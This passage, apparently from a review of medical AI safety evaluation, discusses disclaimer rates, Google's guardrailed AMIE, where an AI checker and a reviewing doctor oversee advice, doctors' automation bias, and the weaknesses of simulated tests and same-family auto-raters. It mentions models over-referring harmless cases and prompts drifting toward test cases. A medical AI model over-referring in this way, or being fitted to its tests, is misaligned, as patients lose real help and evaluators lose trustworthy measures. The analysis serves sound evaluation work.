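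If the model adds a disclaimer, a referral or a "probably" to its recommendation, the woman still receives that recommendation, even if it is dangerous. Withholding the advice removes that risk but leaves her to decide alone about the nine o'clock tablet. Only handing the question over to a clinician gives her an answer from someone who can take responsibility for it.

### How often models give disclaimers

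Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, looked for disclaimers in models' answers to 500 common health questions and 1,500 medical images. They ran the tests between February and April 2025 and grouped the models by release year. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2022, gave a disclaimer in 26.3% of its text answers, while four models from 2025 averaged 0.97%. Questions about medication safety had the lowest rate, 2.5% across all years, so the woman with the rash would be among those least likely to see a disclaimer.

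The paper reports that the share of answers about images that included a disclaimer fell from 19.6% for 2023 models to 1.05% for 2025 models, but the 2025 figure doesn't fit the paper's other results. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a disclaimer in 68.8% of its answers about chest X-rays and in about 26% of those about mammograms and skin photographs. A simple average of the four 2025 models across the three image types is about 10%, and the same method reproduces the paper's figure for text. Disclaimers on images therefore seem to have become less common, but by much less than the paper reports.

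In July 2025, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues sent 227 real patient questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3 (*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, 2026). Of the 908 replies, 97% advised seeing a professional and fewer than 1% contained neither a disclaimer nor a referral. These results are compatible with those of Sharma and colleagues, who counted only explicit statements that the model isn't a doctor or can't replace one, and did not count "I suggest you consult your physician".

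A doctor and a psychologist had judged about a third of the questions suitable for self-care or a delayed visit, but GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 3 mostly told these patients to see a doctor too, which makes the 97% less reassuring. Because nearly everyone is referred, the woman can learn little about her own rash from being referred. The models did give more urgent referrals to patients with more urgent problems, so the wording was some indication of urgency.

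Newer models' use of disclaimers also differs between text and images. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, tested ten models on back pain in November 2025, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Using a broad definition that included advice to consult a doctor, they found disclaimers in 82.8% of text answers and 28% of answers about images. The image figure comes from only five cases, and three asked for a radiology report, which a model may reasonably take as a request from a professional.

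How often GPT-4o gives a disclaimer depends heavily on the task and on what counts as a disclaimer. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, it gave one in 96.9% of its answers about children's hip X-rays. For mammograms, Sharma and colleagues found rates between 0% and 11.7%, depending on the version. No single percentage describes how often general-purpose models give disclaimers, and all the models in these studies now have successors.

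It is also unclear how much disclaimers help. Reis and colleagues cite research suggesting that disclaimers barely change what people think or do, but also an experiment in which people who heard one were more likely to contact a health professional. Disclaimers would be most useful if they appeared mainly on risky answers. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* checked this with invented eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, it found almost no correlation between how often answers carried a disclaimer and how often they were potentially harmful, so a patient couldn't have used the disclaimers to tell which answers to distrust.

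### How guardrailed AMIE hands over a case

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (July 2025), Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues at Google describe guardrailed AMIE, a version of AMIE that withholds its advice and passes the case to a doctor. The doctor reviews the case after the conversation, so nobody has to watch the chat live. The researchers built the system as a scaffold around Gemini 2.0 Flash.

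The system must not give individualized medical advice, which Vedadi and colleagues define to include tailored advice about tests, lifestyle changes and referrals. Taken literally, this definition would stop the system from telling the woman to see a doctor today, so anyone who adopts it needs a separate rule for emergencies.

A consultation works like this:

1. In the intake phase, a dialogue agent takes the patient's history and updates a summary before each reply. It moves on when it has enough for a first differential diagnosis or reaches a limit on turns.
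2. In the validation phase, the agent keeps a hidden differential, as multimodal AMIE does, and asks questions to tell the possible diagnoses apart. This phase ends when the agent is confident or reaches another turn limit.
3. In the closing phase, the agent summarizes the conversation, asks the patient to correct it, and invites questions. It then explains that a doctor will receive the transcript.
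4. Throughout all three phases, a second agent checks every reply before the patient sees it. If it finds individualized advice, it revises the reply, up to three times.
5. After the conversation, another agent writes a SOAP note, a standard medical record with four parts: what the patient reports (subjective), measurements and test results (objective), the likely diagnoses (assessment), and what to do next (plan). It also drafts a message to the patient.
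6. A doctor opens the case on a screen called the clinician cockpit, which shows the transcript, the note and the draft message side by side. The doctor can edit the note and the message, then either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

The second agent is a safeguard in case the dialogue agent gives individualized advice when a worried patient presses for it. Its instructions define such advice and include many examples. In one test conversation, a patient asked whether the problem could be something serious like cancer, and AMIE replied that it couldn't "provide a diagnosis or discuss specific possibilities at this time".

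In the rash case, the system would ask about fever, blisters and other medicines, then draft a message about tonight's tablet. The woman would see the message only after a doctor approved it.

### The study of 60 scenarios

Vedadi and colleagues tested AMIE in text consultations with patient actors. Each actor played the same scenario three times: with AMIE, with an early-career primary care doctor, and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. In the United States, nurse practitioners and physician assistants treat patients themselves, often with some oversight from a doctor. Both groups of clinicians followed the same rule against giving advice that AMIE did, and wrote their own notes and patient messages.

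Experienced primary care doctors then reviewed every case in the cockpit without knowing who had done the intake. A separate panel of doctors rated the results, and an AI model scored diagnostic accuracy.

| Measure | Guardrailed AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individualized advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
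| Patient message approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

AMIE withheld advice in 54 of the 60 consultations, one fewer than the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The lapses were mostly minor. In one borderline case, AMIE said it would be helpful for a patient to keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings. The raters found no definite individualized advice in AMIE's replies, but found it in 15% of the early-career doctors' scenarios. Before the reviewing doctor had approved the plan, one early-career doctor told a pregnant patient that they would order blood tests to adjust her epilepsy medicine.

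These percentages are less exact than they look, because only one rater checked each consultation. When three people labelled 1,309 turns from earlier AMIE conversations, they agreed only 80% of the time on whether a turn contained individualized advice.

AMIE also covered 64.2% of the red-flag questions listed for the scenarios, compared with 40.0% and 51.7% for the two human groups. Vedadi and colleagues note that a good clinician wouldn't ask every question on such a list, so leaving some out doesn't necessarily mean missing a danger. Still, the reviewing doctor often had to work without answers that the scenarios' writers considered important.

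Reviewing an AMIE case took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation. This is a rough estimate because the consultation times come from the earlier study by Tu and colleagues, and it leaves out any follow-up consultations. If the 6.7% of cases without an approved message each needed a full consultation, the saving would fall to about 33% (1 − 0.60 − 0.067 ≈ 0.33). Reviewing was also hard work. AMIE's notes were much longer than those from the human groups, and doctors spent slightly more time on its cases than on theirs.

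### Whether the review catches errors

The reviewing doctors' edits improved AMIE's diagnosis in 4 of 60 scenarios, worsened it in 13 and made no difference in the other 43. For the early-career doctors' cases, edits improved the diagnosis in 12 of 60.

This result seriously weakens the case that a doctor's approval makes the diagnosis more accurate, but it doesn't prove that the doctors failed to catch errors. AMIE's full list of diagnoses included the right one in 91.7% of scenarios, which left only about five where the doctors could add it. A strong draft also has more room to get worse than to get better. Some of the apparent damage may reflect the raters' preference for seeing AMIE's reasons for its diagnoses, which the reviewers often deleted to shorten the notes.

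Vedadi and colleagues don't report the share of wrong drafts that the doctors corrected, which would be a more useful figure, but they do describe which kinds of problem the doctors fixed. The doctors consistently corrected invented or misremembered details, probably because they could compare the note with the transcript beside it. AMIE's notes contained such errors at about the same rate as the humans' notes. In one case, AMIE missed that the patient had pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. The doctors also often added advice to seek more urgent care.

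Other research also suggests that review works well for errors a reader can see. *For the record*, a review of voice technology for clinical notes, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, but that omissions may be particularly hard to spot. If AMIE never asked the woman about sores in her mouth, neither the transcript nor the note would mention them. The cockpit gave the doctor no way to ask her a quick question, and doctors said in interviews that they wanted more flexible ways to contact patients.

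The raters considered the final decision appropriate in 50.0% of AMIE's cases. In 43.3% they thought the doctor hadn't edited the message appropriately, and in the remaining 6.7% there wasn't enough information to send one. The doctors and raters may have disagreed about good practice, especially as the doctors hadn't been trained for this task. Even so, these figures give little reason to assume that an approved message is correct.

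### Doctors who follow wrong advice

A doctor may also miss an error because the draft is persuasive. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation despite evidence against it. The most direct way to measure it is to see what doctors do when the advice is wrong.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA and could change their own. CORA is built on Llama 4 Scout and cites medical sources. Seeing its answers raised the physicians' average accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

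By the paper's counts, CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The physicians had been right in 48 of these before they saw CORA's answer but in only 31 afterwards, so as reviewers they caught about a third of its errors. Their final accuracy was also lower than CORA's own, which works out at 87.5%. They would have scored higher by accepting every answer, though they would have caught none of the errors.

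Citations seemed to make wrong advice more convincing. When physicians had the right answer and CORA had the wrong one, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases (92.0%) if they thought no source supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) if they thought one did. These numbers are small, and the physicians judged the sources themselves, so some may have rated a source as supportive because CORA's answer had already persuaded them. Still, the same problem could arise in the cockpit, where AMIE's note gives reasons for its diagnoses.

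Doctors trained to use AI critically can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o, which about 70% of them did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in the advice for three of the cases. These doctors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those whose advice had no planted errors.

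Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. If the whole difference came from the three cases with planted errors, accuracy on those cases was about 29 percentage points lower.

Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers.

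Some experiments give much lower figures, partly because they calculate them differently. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. Wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, but the 560 include assessments in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. By the same calculation, the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study gave up a right answer when CORA was wrong in only 17 of 736 decisions, or about 2%. Time pressure in the tumour experiment didn't make these reversals more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger, which matters for a doctor with a long queue of drafts to approve.

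Doctors in real clinics may be more critical of AI output than these experiments suggest. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in which some doctors received a chatbot's report before seeing the patient. A classifier could barely tell their notes from those of doctors without the report, which is evidence against wholesale copying. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in pilots used few AI-drafted replies to patients and nearly always had to edit the ones they used. These results show that doctors don't simply approve whatever they receive, but measuring how many errors they catch would require knowing which reports and drafts were wrong.

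*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomized experiments use fixed written cases or structured tasks instead of consultations in progress. A doctor who can examine the patient is more likely to notice when the advice doesn't fit. But a doctor reviewing a case in the cockpit also works from text, so the written experiments are fairly realistic for this kind of review.

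### Making the review stronger

A clinic could ask doctors to write down their own diagnosis before they see the draft. This would give them a view to defend but use some of the time the handover saves. It also may not be enough, since the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study answered first and still gave up 17 of their 48 correct answers when CORA was wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI advice improved diagnosis as either a first or a second opinion. The doctor working with AI was not automatically better than the AI alone in either role.

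Longer explanations may not stop biased AI advice from misleading clinicians. *AI Consilium* also cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which such advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect.

Warnings look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomized trial of 72 doctors who received advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained planted errors in three of the six cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three different AI models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one helped. The traffic light will fail when all three models make the same mistake, and a green light on wrong advice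 might make the doctor less careful.

A clinic can test how well its doctors review drafts by occasionally planting errors in drafts that never reach a patient. The share of errors they catch would be a much better measure than the share of messages they approve. The planted errors should include missing questions as well as wrong diagnoses.

### Responsibility when edits add little

One reply to this evidence is that a doctor's approval matters even if it rarely improves the diagnosis. Vedadi and colleagues start from the fact that diagnosis and treatment are regulated, and a licensed professional must remain accountable for them. Reis and colleagues note that doctors remain legally liable for what happens to their patients, whether or not AI informed the decision.

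The woman with the rash would benefit from a doctor's involvement in ways that accuracy scores don't measure. A doctor can prescribe a different epilepsy medicine, arrange a blood test and record the reaction so that nobody gives her the same drug again. She also knows whom to contact if the rash gets worse. A doctor who is accountable for the result has a reason to reject a draft that seems doubtful, and the reviewers in the AMIE study could do so by requesting a follow-up.

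Making a doctor responsible protects patients only if the doctor can act on that responsibility. A doctor who approves long notes under time pressure, and can't ask the patient a question, may be blamed for errors they had little chance of catching. Having someone to complain about afterwards is of some value to the patient, but it doesn't make the advice safer. The case for a doctor's approval is much stronger when the doctor has enough time, can contact the patient, and later finds out what happened.

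### Unfamiliar rules and waiting patients

The AMIE study doesn't show that AI does intake better than clinicians do in their normal work. Doctors usually form and discuss a diagnosis while they take a history, but in the study they had to keep it to themselves. They also had to work by text chat, without training in the format or the rules. Vedadi and colleagues say that, for these reasons, the study probably underestimates clinicians. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants may have done better than the early-career doctors partly because they were more used to this kind of restricted intake.

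The patients were also unusually easy to satisfy. The researchers had told the actors not to expect a diagnosis during the chat, and the actors rated AMIE above both human groups for empathy and listening. Real patients who have spent half an hour answering questions may be much less happy to wait for the answer. Some will ask an ordinary chatbot instead, which will probably answer, and withholding the advice will not have protected them.

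The study measured how long doctors spent on each review, but the patient's wait also depends on when a doctor opens the case. Waiting until tomorrow may do no harm if the patient has a mild rash from a new soap, but for the woman on lamotrigine, whose next tablet is due at nine, even a perfect message at ten would come too late. The system should therefore tell her when the doctor will reply and, if that will be after her next tablet is due, connect her to someone who can decide now. While she waits, it could give her general information that clinicians have approved in advance for everyone who takes the medicine, such as which changes in a rash need emergency care.

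## Simulated consultations as evidence of safety

The patients in the guardrailed AMIE study were actors, as in most tests of AMIE, so none of them was ill or needed treatment. Researchers have good reasons to work this way. They can stage a heart attack without endangering anyone, give the same case to an AI system and a doctor, and know the right answer in advance. But a good score in a simulation supports a claim of safety only with the help of an argument like this one:

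1. Simulated patients behave like real ones.
2. The cases include the situations in which a system could do serious harm.
3. The raters notice harm when it occurs.
4. The comparison with doctors is fair.
5. So a system that scores at least as well as doctors will be at least as safe in use.

Google researchers Palepu and Schaekermann (2026) write in *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* that actors can't fully reproduce real encounters. They call for studies with real patients "before any conclusions about real-world utility can be drawn".

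### Multimodal AMIE against primary care doctors

The best-known simulation of consultations with pictures compared multimodal AMIE with primary care doctors. Saab and colleagues published it in *Nature Medicine* in May 2026 and call it exploratory. They adapted the design Tu and colleagues had used for the original, text-only AMIE. In each of 105 scenarios, the same actor had one text chat with AMIE and one with a doctor, in random order and without knowing which was which. Three specialists then rated each consultation.

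AMIE did better than the doctors on 29 of 32 measures, including 7 of the 9 that concern images. In the preprint of May 2025, however, the 9 image measures are separate from the 32. The preprint also gives two figures for the number of actors, 25 in the abstract and 20 in the description of the participants. Neither discrepancy changes the finding that AMIE did better overall.

The result for diagnostic accuracy is less uniform. In the preprint, AMIE's lists of diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors' overall, but when Saab and colleagues separated the scenarios by type, the lead was statistically significant only for clinical documents, not for skin photographs or ECGs. The team suggests that the smaller samples may explain this, which is plausible because a real advantage can fail to reach significance with few cases. Still, the clearest evidence that AMIE diagnoses better than doctors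 comes from documents such as laboratory reports, which are mostly words and numbers.

AMIE was also not significantly better at avoiding reports of findings that weren't in the image. This may matter more for safety than several of the measures on which it did better.

### Patients who cooperate

The actors were easier to interview than many patients would be. The scenario stayed on screen next to the chat, so they didn't have to remember when a symptom had started. Each picture was ready to send as a link, so they didn't have to undress and take photos in poor light or look for last year's blood test.

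To test faster during development, Saab and colleagues replaced the actor with a second AI model. They instructed it to answer truthfully in short, casual language, follow rules about politeness, and release information gradually so as not to overwhelm the system asking the questions. A simulated patient will contradict itself or dismiss a dangerous symptom, as real patients sometimes do, only if somebody writes that into the case.

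The team varied the AI patients' personalities, using random mixtures of traits such as anxiety and talkativeness, and AMIE's scores barely changed. This is mildly reassuring, but the medical facts stayed the same. The changes mostly affected the patient's tone, although they could also alter how much the patient revealed and when. A patient who gives wrong information, however politely, is a much harder test than one who is merely rude.

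The Oxford trial gives the most direct evidence against the first premise. When GPT-4o played the participants, it named a relevant condition far more often than real people did. A developer who had tested only with simulated users would therefore have greatly overestimated how much the chatbots helped.

Blinding actors to whether they are talking to AMIE or a physician lets them rate both fairly, but it also makes them less realistic as patients. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people described their symptoms less well when they believed they were talking to an AI chatbot instead of a physician. Blinded actors give AMIE the kind of history that people give to doctors, but patients in real use should know that they are talking to a machine.

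AI patients have a further limitation when the system being tested is supposed to look at something. Nagda and colleagues tested a video version of AMIE, built on Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with an AI patient that could speak but had no body to show. If AMIE asked the patient to press on its abdomen, the simulator returned a caption describing the patient pressing on the lower right side and wincing, so AMIE received the visual finding as text. The full system earned 87% of the available points in these simulations, but that score is almost no evidence of whether it would notice a wince on camera.

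### What the cases leave out

Saab and colleagues chose skin photographs and ECGs from public collections, and scenario writers then invented histories to go with them. Specialists checked that a confident diagnosis required both the image and the history. The team acknowledges that an invented history may not match what really happened to the person in the photograph.

Writing a patient's history to fit a known answer can make a case too tidy, because the writer will naturally include the clues that point to it. A referee raised a similar concern in the published peer reviews of *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, by Liévin and colleagues. The referee called one of the paper's examples, a case of phaeochromocytoma (a rare tumour that raises blood pressure), "really contrived" because the disease doesn't usually present so obviously, and wondered what the other cases were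 like.

The answer key may also be less reliable than an exam's. Saab and colleagues chose skin photographs and ECGs with highly ambiguous diagnostic labels to make the scenarios hard. For some of these images, a diagnosis marked wrong may have been reasonable or even correct. This adds noise to the accuracy results for the two types of image on which AMIE's lead was uncertain.

The 100 scenarios in the video study left out children, pregnancy, skin disease, and breast and genital complaints, partly because actors can't portray them or shouldn't have to. The test would therefore not have included possible pre-eclampsia or possible meningitis in a child, two emergencies that the WhatsApp health services in Kenya and South Africa had to handle. The actors were 20 to 75 years old, and the team had difficulty recruiting older ones, although older patients are more likely to have several illnesses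 at once.

The video study also shows how much a simulation with actors can miss. AMIE ranked the correct diagnosis first in 91% of scenarios, and the doctors did so in 77%. Nagda and colleagues separately tested the same system on 500 short scenes, more than half taken from videos of real patients, and had another Gemini model rate it. It scored 59% on average, but 24% for tremor and 3% for nystagmus, an involuntary flicking of the eyes that can help doctors tell a stroke from an inner-ear problem in a dizzy patient.

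These results are compatible because a system that misses a visible sign can often make up for it by asking the right question, and because actors can't produce some signs. But someone who knew only the 91% result would have had no reason to suspect the 3% result.

A case set must also deliberately include facts that emerge late. Saab and colleagues concede that multimodal AMIE's fixed phases may be too rigid when a patient mentions an allergy after hearing the plan. If every actor reveals allergies when asked about medicines, no scenario will test whether AMIE changes the prescription after a late disclosure.

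Even a well-chosen set of 105 cases is small for measuring rare harm. A system that made no dangerous errors in them could still have a true rate of such errors as high as about 2.8% on similar cases, because a system with that rate has a 5% chance of completing 105 cases without one (0.972¹⁰⁵ ≈ 0.05). If only 15 of the cases were emergencies, by the same calculation its failure rate on emergencies could be as high as about 18% (0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05).

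### Whether raters notice harm

In the video study, independent doctors scored each consultation against a 20-point checklist written for that case. On average, AMIE earned 83% of the points and the doctors it was compared with earned 68%. In free-text comments, some evaluators noted cases in which AMIE didn't advise the patient about red flags, but Nagda and colleagues don't report how often this happened. If a warning is worth one point out of twenty, a consultation that omits it can still score 95%, even if the omission could be fatal.

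Combining raters' verdicts can also hide harm. Saab and colleagues compared AMIE with the doctors by taking the majority verdict of the three specialists. This is a sensible way to decide which consultation was better, but a poor way to find a danger that is easy to overlook. If each specialist independently has a 30% chance of noticing an unsafe instruction, there is about a 66% chance that at least one will notice it, but only about a 22% chance that two or more will. Safety reviewers should therefore follow up any report of harm, even from a single specialist, before combining the verdicts.

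Specialist review is slow and expensive, so developers also use automated raters. Saab and colleagues gave theirs the correct diagnosis along with each simulated consultation. This makes a wrong diagnosis much easier to spot, but helps less in judging whether advice such as "wait two weeks" was safe.

To check the auto-rater, the team randomly picked one specialist's rating of each conversation as the reference. The auto-rater's rankings agreed with that reference about as often as a second specialist's did.

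That is a reasonable test, but it has limits beyond its use of older, text-only conversations. It compares rankings, so it gives stronger support to claims that one version of AMIE is better than another than to claims about an absolute rate of harm. Its standard also depends on how well the specialists agree. If two specialists often disagree about what counts as a poor management plan, an auto-rater can match them and still miss many poor plans.

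Agreement is especially misleading when harm is rare. Suppose that clinicians find unsafe advice in 4 of 100 conversations and an auto-rater finds none. The two agree on 96% of conversations, although the auto-rater is useless. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

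Here chance agreement is also 96%, because a rater who always answers "safe" will agree with the clinicians that often, regardless of what the conversations contain. Kappa is therefore 0. Saab and colleagues guard against the same mistake by including a chance baseline that accounts for how common each rating is. For safety, the simpler and more useful figure is the share of conversations rated unsafe by clinicians that the auto-rater also rated unsafe.

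### Raters from the same family

An auto-rater is most likely to miss errors that it would have made itself. If a model has wrongly learned to advise that a certain kind of mole can wait, a closely related model will probably rate that advice as correct. This risk was greater in some of the multimodal AMIE simulations, because Gemini 2.0 Flash conducted and rated the interview and also helped generate the patient's history.

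Liévin and colleagues provide some evidence of such favouritism. While developing AMIE's disease-management version, they had Gemini 1.5 Pro compare plans written by their Gemini-based system with the reference plans for the same cases. It had to choose the better plan on nine criteria, including safety. On average, it chose the generated plans 75 to 95% of the time, depending on how they were produced. The team shuffled the order of the plans, so their position can't explain this result.

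Liévin and colleagues interpret the result as consistent with earlier findings that AI judges favour AI-written text, although the generated plans may have won partly because they were better. They acknowledge that judges can prefer both their own style and longer answers, and two of the nine criteria explicitly rewarded detail. The team used the scores mainly to compare versions of its own system, which is safer because a bias that helps every version about equally won't change their order.

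Comparing systems from different companies is riskier. In an invented example, system A gives unsafe advice in 10% of conversations and system B in 8%. The auto-rater belongs to the same model family as A and detects only half of A's errors but 90% of B's. It therefore reports rates of 5% for A and 7.2% for B, so A wrongly appears safer.

Using a judge from another model family reduces this risk but does not remove it, because models from different companies learn from much of the same text. Clinicians can estimate how many unsafe conversations the judge misses by reading a random sample of those it passed, which they could not do from the flagged conversations alone. Suppose the judge flags 50 of 1,000 conversations, and clinicians confirm that 40 of these are unsafe. They then read 100 of the 950 it passed and find 3 more. That suggests the judge missed about 28 or 29 unsafe conversations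 among the 950 and caught only about 58% of the total (40 of roughly 68.5). This estimate is rough because the sample contained only three missed cases.

Nagda and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated patients varied somewhat from run to run, that their auto-raters didn't always give the same conversation the same score, and that the scores may not precisely match those of clinicians. They used the automated tests to see whether a change helped, and say the tests can't replace studies with actors and human raters.

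### Benchmarks that grade one reply

Some benchmarks, the best-known being HealthBench, avoid simulating a patient by stopping after one reply. An evaluator checks the model's next message in a health conversation against criteria that physicians wrote for that conversation. If a user asks which painkiller to take, a criterion could reward the model for asking about pregnancy or kidney disease before it recommends one. HealthBench can therefore test whether a model asks for missing context, but not how it uses the answer.

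A total score also combines criteria about asking questions with other criteria, so it doesn't show how often the model asked when it should have. *Linking Knowledge to Care* measures follow-up questions separately, and Handler, Bedi and Shah do the same for premature answers, which were still common among frontier models.

The September 2026 results from KlinikeBench look better, with the best models raising about 90% of the essential topics. But that test sets the model up to conduct an interview. People at home usually just ask a question, and a model that interviews well when instructed to may otherwise answer immediately, without asking for more information. A good test set should include both situations.

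### Doctors on an unfamiliar channel

The doctors in the multimodal AMIE study had to consult by text chat. Saab and colleagues admit that this may have held them back, since doctors are more used to hearing and seeing their patients. A pilot in the video study, with 20 scenarios, gives some idea of how much this matters. Doctors and AMIE each consulted by text, audio and video, and the table shows the average share of checklist points they earned.

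| | Text | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, all points | 55.6% | 66.7% | 68.9% |
| AMIE, all points | 72.4% | 73.7% | 79.7% |
| Doctors, history taking | 57.5% | 77.5% | 72.5% |
| AMIE, history taking | 78.3% | 78.3% | 81.7% |

AMIE led the doctors by almost 17 points overall in text chat but by only 7 when both could speak. In history taking, its lead fell from more than 20 points by text to less than one by audio. A text-only study would have suggested that AMIE was much better at questioning patients, when a large part of the difference seems to have come from making doctors type.

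The pilot was small, however, and a Gemini model did all the scoring. The uncertainty is wide, and the doctors' overall score by video could be anywhere from 58% to 79%. The pilot's version of AMIE also used newer models than the 2025 multimodal version, so subtracting 10 points from the earlier result would not correct it.

Text chat also doesn't explain all of AMIE's lead. In the main video study, which used human evaluators and 100 new scenarios, AMIE scored 15 points higher than doctors on video calls. The doctors were at a disadvantage here too, because they had to keep their cameras off to match AMIE, which has no face. Much of AMIE's advantage came from observing and examining the patient, where it earned 74% of the points and the doctors 47%. Some of those examinations may not have been worth doing, since AMIE's video version earned far more of these points than its text version but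 was about equally accurate in diagnosis.

The choice of measures can also favour one side. One of the image measures that Saab and colleagues designed is whether the doctor acknowledged the picture and referred to it. AMIE's scaffold makes the model describe every image, so AMIE does well on this measure almost automatically. In one of the team's examples, a doctor used the patient's photographs to reach a diagnosis but never mentioned them in the chat. Telling patients what the picture shows is good practice, but failing to do so is a communication fault that doesn't necessarily put the patient in danger.

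AMIE also had help with the forms that it and the doctors completed after each chat. It could search the web while writing its management plan, and in the later video study it wrote several drafts and merged them. Such help is legitimate if the system would have it in a clinic, but unless the doctors have the time and tools to do the same, the study compares their first written answers with AMIE's researched ones.

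A comparison also depends on which doctors take part and how they behave. After receiving the scenarios and conversations from the disease-management study, one of the journal's referees called a doctor's conduct in the first scenario "highly questionable" because the doctor jumped to a conclusion without asking further questions. The referee found the doctor in a second scenario much more typical. Another referee pointed out that the study judged doctors from India and Canada partly by their use of British guidelines. Gemini 1.5 Flash, AMIE's base model, generated the questions for the same paper's test of medication knowledge. Pharmacists revised them, but the questions may still have favoured information already in the model.

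All these studies come from Google, which chose the cases, measures and comparison groups for its own system. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the multimodal study and employs or used to employ everyone who wrote it. The prompts and code haven't been released. The results may still be right, and the specialists who rated the consultations weren't told which ones were AMIE's, although its style may have given it away. But designing a test involves dozens of small choices, and even an honest developer will find it hard not to favour what its system does well.

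A system can make a different impression when outsiders try it. The referee who criticized the doctor also tried the disease-management version of AMIE, found it slow, and thought many of its questions were more like a medical student's than those of someone working towards a diagnosis. One person's trial is weak evidence, but this referee had no reason to want the system to succeed.

### From a good score to safe use

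None of the four premises holds fully for multimodal AMIE, and the one about dangerous situations is the weakest. The conclusion also depends on how errors are distributed, which the premises don't cover. Even if AMIE made exactly as many serious errors as the average doctor, its errors might be distributed differently. Different doctors make different mistakes, and a colleague or pharmacist may catch them, but a single model used by millions of people can repeat the same mistake with every patient who has the same symptoms.

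Simulated consultations provide much stronger evidence when a system fails than when it passes. A model that misses a heart attack when an actor describes the symptoms truthfully and has all the facts ready is unlikely to do better with a frightened patient who leaves out many of them. Developers can therefore use simulations to reject a system or find what needs fixing, and to test how it handles emergencies that would be unethical to leave to an unproven system. A pass justifies a supervised trial, but not unsupervised use.

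### What a test set should report

An average score is a poor basis even for that decision, because two systems can each give unsafe advice in 10% of conversations and be dangerous in different ways. Suppose a developer runs the same 100 cases five times. System A fails the same 10 cases in every run, while system B has a 10% chance of failing any case. A single run can't distinguish them, but over five runs A fails 10 different cases at least once and B fails about 41 (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41). The developer can find A's failures and try to fix them, but until then a patient with one of those conditions will get bad advice however often they ask. B's patients might get better advice by asking again, but excluding particular conditions wouldn't protect them.

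The table suggests what to report for every model and version, with the number of cases behind each figure.

| What to report | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Worst outcomes | Every conversation that could have led to serious harm, with its transcript |
| Repeated runs | The share of cases with at least one unsafe result in five or more runs |
| Asking | The share of cases with a decisive fact or picture missing in which the model asks for it |
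| Early commitment | The share of cases in which the model names a diagnosis or gives advice before it has the facts that clinicians judged necessary |
| Missed red flags | The share of urgent cases in which the model doesn't send the patient to care quickly enough |
| Improper advice | The share of cases reserved for a clinician in which the model gives individualized advice anyway |
| Needless caution | The share of harmless cases in which the model sends the patient to urgent care or refuses to help |

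Without the last row, a model could do well by sending everyone to hospital. The cases should also include patients who contradict themselves, mention the red flag only at the end, or can't supply a photograph.

The test set needs far more urgent cases than a typical simulation has. If a model misses none of 300 urgent cases, its true failure rate on similar cases is probably below about 1%. Running 30 cases ten times each doesn't give the same assurance, because it measures how consistent the model is on those 30 cases, not how it handles emergencies the writers didn't think of.

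When rerunning the set after a model update, the developer should list every case that went from safe to unsafe, even if the average improved. Some cases must stay hidden from the people who adjust the prompts, or the prompts will gradually become tailored to the test. Nagda and colleagues partly addressed this by using separate scenarios for their pilot and main study. For a system that patients will use, an outside group should write and hold the hidden cases, so that the developer can't choose which dangers the test includes.

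## Supervised trials with patients and regulatory approval

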